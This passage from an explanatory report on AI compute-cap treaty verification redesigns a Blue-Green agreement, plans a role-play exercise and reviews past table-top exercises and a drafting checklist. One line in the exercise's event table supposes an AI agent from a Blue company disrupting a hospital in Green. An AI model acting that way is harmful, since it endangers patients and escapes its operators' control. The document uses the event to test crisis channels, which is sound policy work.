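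### The redesigned agreement

The lapse and the disputed building are the two cases worth running again. Before that, Blue and Green make these changes.

| Change | Main cost |
|---|---|
| The incident channel and a three-year fallback agreement become separate instruments. The fallback covers published chip totals, preserved records, non-interference with satellites and a restart timetable | About ten extra staff in each capital |
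| The main agreement continues for two years unless a state objects six months before it ends | An inattentive government may stay bound longer than it wanted |
| Foreign suppliers report chip sales to both countries to a neutral secretariat | Suppliers must agree, and someone must pay |
| If the council can't decide, the last budget continues, a deputy takes over, and the cap falls to a third each year | The cap may become too strict if progress slows |
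| Each state may demand five challenge inspections a year without the other's consent | Each must open up to five sites of its rival's choosing |
| No state may use force over a suspected site until inspectors have reported or the host has refused them, for at most three days | A guilty state gains up to three days |
| If one side withdraws its inspectors, the other may publish notice of its permitted runs instead of seeking approval or switching chips off | Less checking of medium-sized runs |

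The staffing figure assumes two people on duty at all times. That requires 336 working hours a week, which is more than eight full-time jobs before accounting for leave.

The new text also keeps a complaint confidential until the inspectors have reported. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, attributes much of the INF Treaty's collapse to the parties not making full use of the treaty's consultative body. It argues that governments should raise compliance disputes early and, where possible, in private, because they become less willing to compromise once an accusation is public.

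| Case and date | Original agreement | Redesigned agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse, day 1 | An old register | The same register, plus the incident channel and preserved records |
| Lapse, month 6 | Green has 475,000 to 585,000 chips | 475,000 to 555,000, and one published total |
| Lapse, year 2 | 475,000 to 765,000 chips | 475,000 to 645,000, and four published totals |
| Disputed building, day 1 | Green can block an inspection | Green must admit inspectors within 24 hours |
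| Disputed building, month 6 | Unresolved, or attacked | Settled if it is a cold store; an open breach if Green refused |
| Disputed building, year 2 | Little trust in the agreement | Normal operation, or only the channel and the fallback duties |

The narrower chip estimates assume that supplier records halve the number of chips Green could add unseen, from 10,000 a month to 5,000. The published totals help less than they seem to, because Green could publish any figure between 475,000 and 645,000 in the second year without contradicting what Blue knows.

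None of the changes kept the cap in force after the agreement lapsed. Green objected in time to stop the automatic extension. Keeping the cap for a few months after expiry would only postpone its end, and developers would prepare for the later date. If Blue and Green want the cap to outlast the agreement, they need hardware limits that engineers have not yet built.

In the dispute, an innocent Green gains most from the revised text. Under the original text, it might have refused an inspection out of pride, or because the building held an unrelated secret, and Blue would have assumed it was guilty. Now inspectors would reach the cold store the next day. A guilty Green would refuse them, which would give Blue a clear breach to cite within 24 hours but no way to recover the model.

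10,000 chips could nearly finish a run at the cap during the three-day wait before any use of force. Blue could ask Green to cut the building's power while inspectors travel, and check from space that the building cools down, or warms up if it is a cold store. The power cut would spoil a real cold store's stock, so the agreement should promise compensation.

### Running the test with people

A paper test contains only the moves that its author thought of. A group of people playing governments will usually find others. About 21 players would be enough:

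- six each for Blue and Green, including a leader, a diplomat, an intelligence analyst, a military officer, an engineer and someone from an AI company;
- three for the technical body;
- two for an outside country that might build its own frontier AI;
- four for a control team, which knows the true facts and introduces events.

Players also need to know why the two states signed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* offers a usable story in which governments shut down a dangerous AI system, delete every copy and then restrict the size of new training runs.

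Choosing who plays Green, the other side, deserves the most care. At the Geneva talks in 2024, the Chinese delegation wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A Green team of safety researchers would talk about safety instead, and the exercise would go better than the real negotiations. MacCarthy and Schonander want both governments to pair senior officials with technical experts, and the teams should have the same mixture. The best players for Green are people from the country it represents, perhaps through an unofficial dialogue. The next best are people who have negotiated with that country.

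Green's players should pursue their country's interests without trying to wreck the agreement. The control team can toss a coin to decide whether the suspicious building holds chips, and tell only Green's leader the result, so that Blue can't assume Green is guilty. One Green player could be a provincial official who profits from a local data centre and hides part of it from the capital. The next day, the teams swap countries and play again. If both teams would rather be Blue, the agreement probably favours Blue.

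| Simulated date | Event | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Green stops issuing visas | How long inspections last without new staff |
| Day 3 | An AI agent from a Blue company disrupts a hospital in Green | Whether anyone uses the channel during a dispute |
| Month 2 | The council fails to pass a budget | Whether the default rules work |
| Month 6 | A new method cuts training compute sevenfold | Whether anyone can lower the cap |
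| Year 1 | Green offers to readmit inspectors if Blue drops its sanctions | Whether the restart terms hold |

At each date, a note-taker records whether each provision still works and who could stop it from working. Each team writes down a range for how many chips the other has, and the control team compares that range with the true number. Baker and colleagues judged verification methods on effectiveness, false alarms, confidentiality, security, setup speed and cost, and the same criteria suit the exercise. False alarms matter because a team could catch every violation by making constant accusations.

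### What exercises have found

The Vienna Center brought together 25 diplomats, military experts and policymakers from every UN regional group for a three-day workshop, which included a simulated negotiation over verifying nuclear warheads. Mayhew and colleagues report that participants preferred to agree on a general framework and add detail later. They combined an initial declaration, inspections and electronic tracking, with extra inspections whenever the records disagreed. All of these measures need the host's cooperation. Participants from countries without nuclear weapons also objected that when two nuclear powers check each other, everyone else has to take the result on trust. Other countries would have the same complaint about Blue and Green, which is another reason to publish chip totals.

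The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a simulated treaty negotiation in which agreement was harder to reach. Two and a half hours was far too little time to agree even on provisions that nearly everyone supported. Verification was the hardest subject, because the American team needed strict checks to get a treaty through Congress, while others were content to rely on national interest. A late proposal to require several means of verification, with some choice over which ones, failed to win consensus.

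Exercises on AI crises support settling rules in advance. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals used a government-backed model for cyberattacks, and then an equally capable model with downloadable weights and few safeguards appeared. The officials had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They also found that international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis, and that governments knew only what the developer chose to tell them.

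Results also depend on what the players believe about AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of exercises on artificial general intelligence, AI that roughly matches people across most tasks. Participants' advice to the US government depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who expected whoever built it first to gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. A team testing a treaty should therefore ask players for their views beforehand and put players with different views on each side.

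These exercises simulated making an agreement or responding to a crisis, so they provide little evidence about how an agreement already in force would break down. The European sessions also involved officials from allied countries, and no participant had a reason to deceive the others.

A rupture exercise would have limits. Players lose nothing if they break a treaty, and two simulated years pass in an afternoon, so the exercise doesn't test what happens when inspectors change jobs or people forget how the alert form works. A few runs with 21 people also can't show how likely a rupture is. They are much better at exposing faults than at proving that an agreement is strong, because a way to block an inspection is a real fault no matter who plays the part, while players who find no faults may have missed some.

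### A checklist for judging a draft

A reader can answer these questions from an agreement's text and annexes. The original draft fails all of them except the one about swapping places, which does not apply because the draft has no fallback. The redesigned version still has trouble with deadlines, since a hidden cluster could finish a run in about three days.

| Question | Fault to look for | Possible repair |
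|---|---|---|
| If one body stopped meeting, what else would stop? | A duty, budget or number that depends on a single body | A default that applies without a decision |
| What could outsiders still read if the data exchange ended? | Data with no public version | Totals published twice a year |
| When does each pause end? | A pause with no restart date | A fixed end date and a timetable |
| Could a government close the incident channel to punish the other? | A channel that can be closed as a sanction, or that shares its staff with other talks | A separate instrument with its own staff |
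| Would each side accept the fallback if they swapped places? | A fallback that favours one side, such as supplier reports about only one country | The same reports on both |
| Can the accused state block the check? | A consensus rule for inspections | A yearly quota that needs no consent |
| Could a violation be over before the deadline for answering it? | A five-day reply to a three-day training run | Access within hours |
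| Do all the duties end on the same day? | One expiry date for limits and warnings | Separate end dates, and none for warnings |
| Which numbers go out of date if nobody revises them? | A fixed compute cap | A yearly cut written into the text |
| After one side leaves, who suffers by obeying the rules? | An approval that only the departed side could give | A published notice in its place |
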